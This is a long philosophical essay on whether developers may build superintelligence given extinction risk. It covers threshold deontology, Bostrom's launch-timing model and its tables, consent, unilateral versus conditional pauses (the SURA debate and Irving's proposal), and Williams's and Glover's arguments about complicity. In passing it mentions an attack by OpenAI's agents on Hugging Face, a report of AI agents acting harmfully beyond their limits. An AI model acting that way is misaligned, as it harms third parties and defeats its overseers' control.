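Most people who believe in moral constraints don't think they are absolute. They would say it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save five others, but many would hesitate to say so if the number were a million. Threshold deontology is the view that breaking a constraint is wrong unless it would prevent enough harm. One objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If 1,000 lives are enough, it's hard to see why 999 are not. Defenders can reply that many real distinctions have blurred edges, such as the one between day and night.

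An act has a lesser-evil justification when the harm it would prevent is over the threshold. Building superintelligence can look like a perfect case. If a rival's system would otherwise kill everyone or give a dictatorship permanent control of the world, it seems perverse to refuse to build it because of a rule about imposing risks.

But the developer would be risking the same catastrophe it proposes to prevent. The newcomer with the 4.5% chance of killing everyone also reduces the risk from everyone else's systems from 20% to 14.7%. In expectation, it causes 360 million deaths and prevents 424 million. A consequentialist will approve, but a threshold deontologist normally requires the harm prevented to be many times larger than the harm done, and here it is only about 1.2 times as large.

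The developer can reasonably reply that nobody is being sacrificed for anyone else. When a man kills one person to save five, the one loses everything and the five gain. In this case, the same eight billion people bear the new risk and escape part of the old one, and each of them is slightly more likely to survive. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who will probably die without surgery, even if the operation might kill the patient and improves the odds only a little. If this is the right comparison, a small reduction in risk might be enough to justify building superintelligence.

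The analogy with a surgeon operating on an unconscious patient has two problems. First, the surgeon may assume consent only because the patient can't be asked. A patient who is awake may refuse even an operation that would help, and governments could ask most of the world's eight billion people. Second, the surgeon knows something about the odds, whereas nobody has a good estimate of how much risk the newcomer adds by speeding up the race.

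People who want to stop superintelligence sometimes need a lesser-evil justification too. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that one should obviously be willing to risk war if a foreign lab is working toward superintelligence. A war would kill many people who never agreed to it and had nothing to do with AI. Habryka could say the war would be defensive because the lab threatens everybody, but that alone wouldn't justify killing bystanders. So anyone who accepts his argument can't also say that it is always wrong to risk innocent lives for a good end. They have to argue that the risk of war is smaller than the risk from superintelligence, or better justified, which again requires estimates and comparisons.

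### Bostrom's argument from ordinary deaths

So far, the good end has mostly been to beat a more dangerous rival, but some people think the benefits would justify a large risk even if there were no race. The most careful version of this argument is in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to persuade people that superintelligence might be dangerous, still thinks so, but he argues that the alternative is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical advance in medicine, everyone now alive will eventually die. He therefore compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. At 170,000 deaths a day, 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, die in less than 16 months. In this simple count, a delay of that length loses as many lives as a 1%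 risk of extinction does on average.

His first model is simple. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

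which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Almost nobody thinks the choice is between now and never, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The columns show the risk of extinction if people launched superintelligence today, and the rows show how quickly safety research reduces that risk. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year before it is lived.

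| Yearly reduction in risk | Discount rate | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| None | 3% | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 1% | 3% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 75.8 years |
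| 10% | 0% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 10% | 3% | Launch now | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 15.8 years |
| 50% | 0% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | Wait 7.5 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The most startling results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50% risk and no progress on safety, a 3% discount rate changes the answer from "launch now" to "never". When safety research makes decent progress, the discount rate matters much less, and the best delay is usually between a few months and 16 years.

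The risk that remains at launch is just as important as the delay. Bostrom's formula for the version with no discounting implies that people should stop waiting when the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk is falling. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, and by this formula the best time to launch is when superintelligence still has an 18.6% chance of killing everyone, or about 1.5 billion expected deaths. If safety research halves the risk each year, the best time to launch is when that chance is 3.4%.

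Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. This favours moving quickly towards the system and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

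Bostrom's case bears on both conditions that decided the question under double effect. He thinks that more than a thousand years of healthy life for everyone who survives is a good proportionate to a very large risk. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that alternatives matter. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if we became confident that ordinary medicine would soon reduce age-related decline by 90%, since most of us could then expect to still be alive. So even within Bostrom's model, Yudkowsky's other ways to cure disease are an argument for delay if they arrive soon enough.

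### What the surgery comparison leaves out

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The comparison with surgery makes the omission worse, because consent is a large part of medical ethics. A surgeon who operated on a competent patient without asking would do a serious wrong, even if the operation was in the patient's interest.

Launching superintelligence is also a single gamble taken for everyone, and it doesn't suit everyone equally well. Bostrom says that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy ten-year-old could wait for decades while the risk comes down. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour moving faster. But the gamble can be good on average across eight billion people and still be bad for many of the young, who would lose the most years if it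 failed.

Bostrom also leaves out everyone who isn't born yet, as his title indicates by restricting the paper to "existing people". He has argued elsewhere that long delays can be worthwhile if they make the survival of future generations more likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considered the question from the point of view of humanity as a whole and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. That is far below 97%, though Binder also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks.

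Häggström calls the restriction a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion if it upsets anyone. A reader made a similar complaint in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, predicting that people would quote the surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration and forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the paper's moral view is correct, but that it might be part of the correct view and is worth studying on its own. That seems a fair defence of writing the paper, but it means a developer can't cite the 97% figure as Bostrom's opinion of how much risk is acceptable, all things considered.

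Decker goes further. He thinks that extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and that we must therefore develop AI that might let us live forever, even at a substantial risk to everyone. He gives little weight to future people, since nearly all those who would have lived in a world without advanced AI will never exist if we build it. But his remark about shuffling applies equally to murder, which also brings forward a death that was going to happen anyway. Decker also says that being dead is a matter of complete indifference to the dead. If so, it is hard to see why we should take such risks to avoid it. He could say that more life is good even if death isn't bad, but then extinction would take about 40 good years from the average person.

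Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström believes that the average person would think you were on drugs if you asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Neither gives survey evidence. Even if Decker is right about most people, predicting that they would consent is different from asking them, and someone who already wants to build superintelligence has a motive to predict that they would.

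### Utilitarians at AI companies

Bostrom gets his result by leaving out future beings. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, is more worried about people who count them. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that seeks the greatest total well-being and counts everyone's equally. If AIs can be happy and could vastly outnumber humans, a utilitarian could find the end of humanity acceptable. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that he has himself worked for xAI, another frontier developer, though he said he took a salary of $1 a year and held no shares, to avoid conflicts of interest.

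Several replies appear in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can using evidence and reason. One commenter notes that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction, and that a utilitarian can doubt whether AIs would be happy, or even could be. Another argues that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs still has to solve alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's well-being. These are good reasons for a utilitarian not to rush, but they don't answer the worry about a utilitarian who believes that alignment is solved and the AIs will be happy.

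The first commenter also complains that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism must be wrong because it can lead to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. But ethicists normally count a terrible conclusion against a theory, so the question is whether this one is terrible or just unfamiliar. Most people would call a plan to replace humanity terrible, and a utilitarian has to explain why they are mistaken. The forum discussion doesn't show how many people at AI companies hold this view, though the person who started it thinks some effective altruists sometimes reason this way.

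A consequentialist can also reject all of this reasoning. Anyone who values future human lives, doubts that AIs would be happy and thinks a few more years of research would reduce the risk has a strong consequentialist reason to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection to rushing is that it would destroy the benefits along with everyone who was supposed to enjoy them, and a utilitarian can agree.

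### What the developer believes

Two landlords rent out flats with identical faulty boilers. One thinks his boiler is safe. The other thinks there is a 10% chance that his boiler will kill his tenants, and rents out the flat anyway. The tenants are in equal danger, but only the second landlord has knowingly risked their lives. If a constraint is about what people knowingly do to others, whether someone has broken it depends on what they believe about the risk.

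So if a critic thinks superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone, but a developer sincerely puts the chance at one in a million, the critic can't accuse the developer of knowingly risking everyone's lives. The critic should say that the developer is wrong about the facts, and perhaps careless. The accusation is much more serious when the developer roughly agrees with the critic about the risk.

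Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned (TechCentral.ie). Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026). Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues against building such a technology, and Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls it "capitalist nihilism" for people like Hubinger to keep developing a technology they think might cause extinction.

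The estimates don't prove quite that much. Amodei's 25% is for things going badly, which needn't mean extinction. Hubinger's figure is for AI as a whole, and his own job is to make it safer. Anthropic responded to the warnings by saying its models have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The constraint depends on how much risk a developer believes it is adding or taking on itself, and a company can't dismiss that risk by citing its rivals. If it accepts a 10% risk of extinction overall and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its own system would be the cause, it is taking on a 2% risk of killing everyone, or 160 million expected deaths. It then needs consent or a lesser-evil justification, because it can't claim to have thought the danger was remote.

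If only sincere beliefs counted, though, the rule would reward ignorance. A landlord could avoid doing wrong by refusing to have his boiler inspected, and an AI company could do so by discouraging its staff from estimating the risk or publishing what they find. It is more sensible to judge people by what a reasonable person would believe on the available evidence, including evidence they could easily have looked for. A developer who publishes a high estimate is then no more guilty than a rival who keeps quiet, because the rival can read Hubinger's estimate and probably has much the same evidence about its own models.

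## The case for stopping alone or stopping on conditions

A developer that accepts an estimate like Hubinger's and can't justify the risk can stop. But people who agree that the risk is unjustified disagree about whether one developer should stop while the others carry on. In autumn 2026, much of this disagreement was about SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), a name Scott Alexander coined in his post "Against SURA". Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) answered him point by point in November.

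### What stopping would involve

Alexander describes SURA as three demands on people who are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem.

1. A company that is convinced of this must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
2. An employee who is convinced of this should quit, whether the job is to make models more capable or to make them safer, and even if the company is better than its competitors.
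3. A country that is convinced of this should ban or heavily restrict AI progress at home, even if it expects other countries to carry on.

He adds that the people who make these demands have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

Stopping is less drastic for a company than it sounds, because it could keep selling its existing models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today. But those sales might last only until rivals had something much better, which might not take long. Rodriguez explains that every week a company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers.

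The demand on employees is more contentious because it covers people whose job is to make AI safer. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira that "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic", and said she had called Carlsmith a sellout for joining. One argument for her view is that safety work can help a company build and sell more capable models, and that well-known safety researchers make the company look more responsible than it is. On the other hand, if the company will carry on regardless, it is better for somebody there to do the safety work.

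A country that bans development stops all its own companies at once, so none of them loses ground to another. The race with other countries remains. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, an American ban would give the world about that much time before Chinese developers passed the point where the Americans had stopped, or more if the Chinese had been relying on American progress. It would also use up the lead, which the United States might need later for a pause at a more dangerous stage. Alexander thinks it would be unusual for the United States to be very worried about alignment while China wasn't.

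### Alexander's argument against stopping alone

Alexander is in favour of pausing AI if others pause too. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026), a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps replying as if only the United States would stop. The supporter grants that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's own ranking from later in the year. Alexander's first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to work out a pause among themselves.

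He calls working for a global pause Plan A, and he thinks it is the best plan but probably won't succeed. Many people share his doubts. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects the main criticisms of the scenario the name comes from. The first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it.

If Plan A fails, the world is left with what Alexander calls Plan C. The safety-minded companies build a very powerful and dangerous system as far ahead of everyone else as they can. They use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this is functionally the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race. thezvi agrees with Alexander that, if the plan succeeded, researchers would combine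 enough ordinary safety techniques to keep the AI trustworthy until it could do the alignment research itself.

If a careful company stops, the remaining careful companies may have less time to make the technology safe. Suppose that three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, could build a dangerous system in January, March and July respectively, and that only Cedar is careless. If Ash and Birch cooperate, they have six months to study the system and make it safe. If Ash shuts down, Birch has only the four months from March to July. If Birch shuts down too, Cedar will build the first such system. Resignations have a similar effect when the people who cared most about safety resign, because Ash would still have its six months but would do less safety work in that time.

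Alexander also thinks the two plans need different kinds of work. Plan A needs public awareness, politicians who understand the danger and technology to verify that others have stopped. Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously. He thinks the sensible strategy is to support Plan A while preparing for Plan C. In his view, SURA wrecks those preparations in order to make a global pause slightly more likely, and it might even make one less likely.

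Whether the trade is a bad one depends on how well Plan C would otherwise go. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, which would give humanity a 95% chance of survival, and that Plan C without a pause would give a 75% chance. Humanity's overall chance is then 77%. If SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15%, it is worth doing only if it lowers Plan C's chance of success by less than about 1.2 percentage points. But if Plan C's chance was only 20% to begin with, SURA could lower it by up to about 4.4 points before doing more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they show why pessimists about alignment find SURA more attractive.

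Alexander is more optimistic. In an exchange that thezvi quotes, he puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and gives a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. He says he based the second figure on the idea that a world with such a good plan would be much safer than the world he expects, so its risk should be a little less than half of 25%. His estimate is a rough adjustment to a guess and doesn't come from analyzing how the alignment work would go. Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to think that one group could solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months.

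thezvi isn't sure either way, but he sees several ways in which the risk could be 90% or more. The plan might be unworkable even if everyone did it well, or the companies might do it badly, which he thinks likely from how they perform now. And if they did solve alignment, people might still use the resulting AIs in a way that leads to disaster. He also rejects what he takes to be a source of Alexander's optimism, the idea that AI models inherit virtue by learning to imitate humans. A lead helps with the first two of these problems if it is long enough, but it doesn't help much with the last.

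### Mowshowitz's case for stopping

thezvi's starting point is that if people are helping to build something that might kill everyone, they should probably stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. As he sees it, that is the obvious thing to do, and it is the people who carry on who have to explain themselves.

A careful company's effects on the race and on its rivals are so uncertain that it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. The company could continue indefinitely if critics had to prove that it does harm, but if it has to show that it does good, it should stop until it can.

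Alexander could reply that quitting also gambles with other people's lives, since a careful company that quits might leave everyone in more danger. This is a fair reply for a consequentialist, and the burden of proof should not favour either choice. It is less convincing to someone who accepts a moral constraint against risking everyone's lives, because a company that quits isn't building the thing that might kill everyone.

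thezvi also thinks that Alexander judges SURA by what would happen if everyone followed it. He agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful company shut down and every safety researcher resigned. But a person deciding whether to resign, or whether to call on others to do so, makes only a small difference, and he thinks the direction of that difference is unclear. On balance he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C. Amodei's account of recruiting suggests one way this could happen. If companies adopt safety practices because candidates ask for them, they may also improve their practices when staff leave in protest.

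He also argues that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but that this doesn't mean every person should. A campaigner can spend all her time on a global pause while an engineer elsewhere works on Plan C. This works unless the campaigner's success depends on persuading the engineer to quit, which is what worries Alexander.

Thezvi has no doubt that resignations raise awareness. An employee who gives up a well-paid job to warn of catastrophe is much harder to accuse of hype than the company is. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that one resignation post, in September 2026, "broke containment" and reached pop singers and politicians. But she adds that the public was already angry about data centres and alarmed by the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. So the post is good evidence that a resignation can get attention, but only weak evidence that it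 can bring about a pause.

Attention might also lead to bad laws, so some people in AI safety have been wary of involving the public. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that they worry too much, because the stakes of stopping AI too much are minuscule compared with those of stopping it too little, and even a badly designed regulation will often just slow AI development by accident. But a law that slowed only the careful companies would be what Alexander fears.

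The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause, and thezvi says that only a few people favour SURA in the full form that Alexander attacks.

### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, goes further in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He says that the full form is a straw man and that Alexander admits this deep in his own post. Irving thinks a company can stop first, alone, without giving up on what happens next.

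In his version, a leading developer announces that it has stopped research aimed at making models more capable. It can halt only its frontier training runs, all of them, or it can also halt small experiments aimed at improving capabilities. The narrower stop is less disruptive, but it lets the company keep discovering better methods to use as soon as training resumes.

The company moves the people who were doing this work to alignment, or to improving products based on the models it already has. This keeps a skilled workforce together and some money coming in, and more people work on alignment during the pause than before it.

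The company also decides for itself what counts as capability research. Irving sees this as an advantage, because an industry-wide definition would have to fit companies with different teams and methods, which could argue about it for months. One company can say which of its teams will stop doing what. It would then invite other companies and governments to help improve the definition, so that the pause gradually became one they could join.

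Finally, if the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company starts training again.

Irving's plan answers most of Alexander's objections to SURA. Alexander complains that its supporters have no plan for a race that continues anyway, but under Irving's plan a paused company would rejoin the race. He also fears that careful companies will lose their lead and their safety-minded staff, but a company that pauses as Irving proposes gives up only part of its lead and keeps its staff, so it can still carry out Plan C if it has to.

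The example of the three companies shows what a company gives up by pausing alone. Suppose Ash pauses for two months and neither of the others follows. Ash now finishes its system in March instead of January, level with Birch, and both have four months before Cedar catches up. But Ash has spent the pause on alignment, so it still gets six months of safety work, two of them before it finishes its system.

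The drawback of doing the work early is that Ash's researchers spend those two months studying weaker models. Amodei and Bostrom both think safety research goes better when researchers have highly capable systems to study. If they are right, two months of research might be worth much more once Ash has the dangerous system to study, and Ash should save its lead for later. But if alignment mostly needs slow theoretical work, or if a company in the middle of a race can't be trusted to stop once it has the dangerous system, Ash should use the time now.

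The condition also makes a pause worthwhile when others are much less likely to follow. Suppose that getting everyone to pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If nobody follows, a short pause raises the risk by 1 point because the careful company loses some ground, while a permanent stop raises it by 4 points because the company is gone. The short pause then reduces the expected risk if the chance that others will follow is above 1 in 11 (about 9%). The permanent stop needs a chance above 4 in 14 (about 29%).

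These invented figures assume that a short pause adds one point and that both kinds of stop are equally likely to persuade others. A sceptic could dispute either assumption. If one company's pause had only a 3% chance of bringing about a general one, for instance, the short pause would have to add less than about 0.3 points to be worthwhile. A permanent stop might also impress governments more, since rivals can wait for a short pause to end if they know it soon will.

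### Why a promise may be harder than a pause

It seems easier for a company to agree to stop if the others do than to agree to stop regardless. Any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop alongside the others, and many companies might be willing to stop only if the others do.

Some leaders in AI have tentatively supported pausing or slowing down together. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would also pause, though he added that the coordination would be hard (Shapira plays the clip in *Special Report*). In June 2026, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026).

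None of this is a promise. In March, protesters asked the main AI companies to commit to stopping if every other company in the world agreed to stop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Alexander wrote that this was a reasonable thing to ask for but very unlikely to happen. He noted that Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety policy did not include an explicit commitment.

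Irving's explanation is that a conditional promise requires a company to act on a kind of evidence companies don't usually act on. To pause, a company only has to tell its staff to stop, but to keep a promise to pause if others do, it has to judge whether the others really have paused, or would if it went first. That means interpreting ambiguous signs and guessing how rivals will respond to one another.

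The delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 shows how ambiguous the signs of a pause can be. Anthropic postponed one large training run and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, but UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. If OpenAI had promised to pause whenever Anthropic did, its lawyers could have disputed whether this delay counted as a pause.

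There is some evidence against Irving, though. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, so companies can write rules that depend on what their rivals do. But this rule allows OpenAI to be less careful and doesn't oblige it to do anything, and ambiguous evidence is much easier to act on when it favours what one already wants to do.

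The same temptation affects Irving's own proposal, because a company that has paused must eventually decide whether the others have followed, and its investors will want it to decide that they haven't. Still, a company that wrongly decides this will have paused for a while, whereas one that has only promised to pause if others do may never pause. A company that pauses could limit the temptation by saying in advance when it will decide and what it would accept as proof.

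Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argues in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that Anthropic's June statement wasn't a call for a pause. He calls it a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option the company would probably never take. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes much the same complaint, that a company never has to keep such a pledge if a rival is sure to refuse. These are good reasons to give a company little credit for words alone. They also favor Irving's order of events, in which the company makes the sacrifice before it finds out what the others will do.

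### Can anyone see the pause, and will it end?

A company that defines its own pause can start it quickly, but outsiders may have trouble telling whether anything has stopped. Tech Trenches says nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training it delayed or will see when that training begins. This is a serious problem for Irving, whose pause is meant to persuade others to join, because a rival has little reason to follow a company it suspects of continuing in secret. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), no company can credibly slow down alone, and the labs want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that verifies the slowdown and applies to all of them.

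But verifying that one company has stopped is easier than verifying that all of them have. Outside evaluators with the kind of access Anthropic has begun to provide could confirm that no large training run was under way and that staff had moved to other work. This wouldn't require a treaty, although rivals would have to trust the evaluators.

Some people worry more that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI progress now depends on a huge wave of investment, and that lost momentum will be hard to regain. On this view, a pause probably means an AI winter, a long period in which investors lose interest and progress slows. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. Grace thinks there is little chance that people would stop for an extremely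 long time, because they are not going to forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

This is mainly a disagreement about a long pause by the whole industry. If one company pauses for a few months, its rivals keep the investment going, and under Irving's condition the company resumes work if they don't pause too. Investors didn't seem frightened by Anthropic's six-week delay. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Investors might respond very differently to a two-year pause.

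Companies and employees therefore need a view of both their rivals and the alignment problem before they can choose. The table shows the assumptions behind each option if the aim is to make catastrophe less likely. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is simply forbidden can stop or quit without any of these assumptions.

| Option | What it assumes about rivals | What it assumes about alignment |
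|---|---|---|
| Keep building | They would carry on without this company and take less care, and the careful companies can stay ahead of them. | It is hard enough for extra care to matter, but a lead of some months may be enough to solve it, with help from AI. |
| Conditional pause | Some of them might follow a company that goes first. If none do, they won't get too far ahead before it resumes. | A few months of work on present models is worth at least as much as the part of the lead it uses up. |
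| Unilateral stop | Enough of them will follow, or governments will make them, or they would do no worse than this company. | It is probably too hard to solve during a race, so a short lead is worth little. |
| Individual exit | They and the employer may all carry on, but a public warning could help to change what governments or colleagues do. | The employee's work on it inside the company is worth less than the warning, or than similar work elsewhere. |

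## Whether it matters that someone else would do the same

Most of the calculations so far compare what happens if a company builds superintelligence with what happens if it doesn't. By that standard, a company looks almost harmless if a rival would build it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave two cases that he thought showed what this standard leaves out. They appear in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart, who defended utilitarianism.

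### George and Jim

George has a new PhD in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone with no scruples who would push the research faster. He wants George to take the job partly for that reason.

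Jim is on a botanical expedition when he wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free, but if he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought the first answer was wrong and the second probably right, but he objected to utilitarians finding both obvious. They think people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. He thought it ignored the idea that a person is "specially responsible" for his own actions in a way that he isn't for anyone else's.

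If Jim refuses, he fails to save nineteen people he could have saved, but he doesn't make Pedro shoot anyone. Pedro and the captain have their own aims, and they will carry out the killing. Williams adds that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying, like most people who use the phrase. The same reply applies to a company that says competition leaves it no choice, and to its rival. If a careful company stops and a reckless one builds superintelligence, the reckless one has chosen to build it.

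Williams connected this special responsibility with integrity, which he understood as acting from the commitments people build their lives around, such as a cause, a career or another person. A utilitarian has to treat his own commitments as one source of satisfaction among everyone's, and drop them when doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. George would have to spend his days developing weapons he wants to abolish, only because another chemist is keen to develop them.

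Integrity is a good reason for someone who hates the idea of superintelligence not to help build it, but it is much less useful as an argument against an enthusiast. An engineer who has wanted to build superintelligence since childhood could say that giving it up would violate his integrity. Critics need a different argument against him, such as the constraint on risking other people's lives.

A frontier developer is like Jim in that many lives are at stake, but in other ways it is more like George. Jim acts once and knows what Pedro will do, while George would be taking a job for years because of a prediction about a stranger. Williams also warned that cases like these cut off the agent's other options and leave out how the agent got there. Jim came across the soldiers by accident, whereas AI companies have been drawing one another into the race for a decade.

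### When Glover accepts the excuse

Two years later Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (printed in Polish in the journal *Etyka* in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). His first examples were a weapons scientist much like George and British arms sales to South Africa. If the excuse justifies these, he noted, it also seems to justify overseeing a gas chamber at Belsen, since someone else can always be found to take the job.

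Glover thinks that when people say their actions make only a small difference, they are often misled by the scale of the problem. A donation that saves one person from a famine will not end the famine, but it matters as much as saving one person anywhere else.

He also rejects the excuse when many people each do a little of the same harm. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single baked bean from each of the 100 plates. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed no one, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, the equivalent of stealing one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

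*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, includes a student's objection that one person's share of a harm like the smog in Los Angeles may be too small to make the act wrong. This objection is weaker for superintelligence because the total expected harm is so large. If 10,000 people (an invented figure) together impose a 10% risk of death on everyone alive, each person's equal share is 80,000 expected deaths.

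But the bandits' thefts of beans add up, while George's work would only replace someone else's. Glover thinks the excuse can succeed in cases like his, though less often than people suppose, because taking or refusing a job has effects beyond the work itself. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for something useful to do instead, and the other applicants might not have bothered to look. Taking the job would make the field a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and refusing on principle would make it a little less so. Refusing would also let him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

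Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job so that he can do it badly, working just hard enough to keep it. The scientist would have to deceive people every day and might find it difficult to stay honest in the rest of his life.

Glover thinks the side effects people most often underrate are spirals, in which the number of people who do something influences how many do it next. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too. The AI race looks like a spiral, since worry about Google led to OpenAI, and worry about OpenAI led to Anthropic. Someone who asked in 2015 only whether OpenAI would do better than Google would have overlooked the companies that followed. Resignations can also start a spiral away from building AI if they encourage more resignations, but nobody knows in advance how many it would take.

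Sometimes these effects are very small. Glover imagines an obscure scientist whom nobody would copy, with a large family and hardly any chance of other work. He accepts this scientist's excuse that someone else would do the same. He rejects the view that evil may come into the world, but not through me, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian novelist. In his view, people who refuse to take part in evil while others suffer as a result are too concerned with themselves. He admits that we may admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot the villager, but thinks the man has made the wrong decision.

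Williams had already considered the charge of self-indulgence, and thought it worked only on people who see their reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling. The reluctance may instead express a belief that the act is wrong. Glover replies that such feelings can be mistaken. An atheist who went to church every week as a child may feel guilty for lying in bed on a Sunday morning, and he is right to ignore the guilt. Both points seem correct, so a developer's horror at building superintelligence is a reason to look for an argument against building it, but can't replace one.

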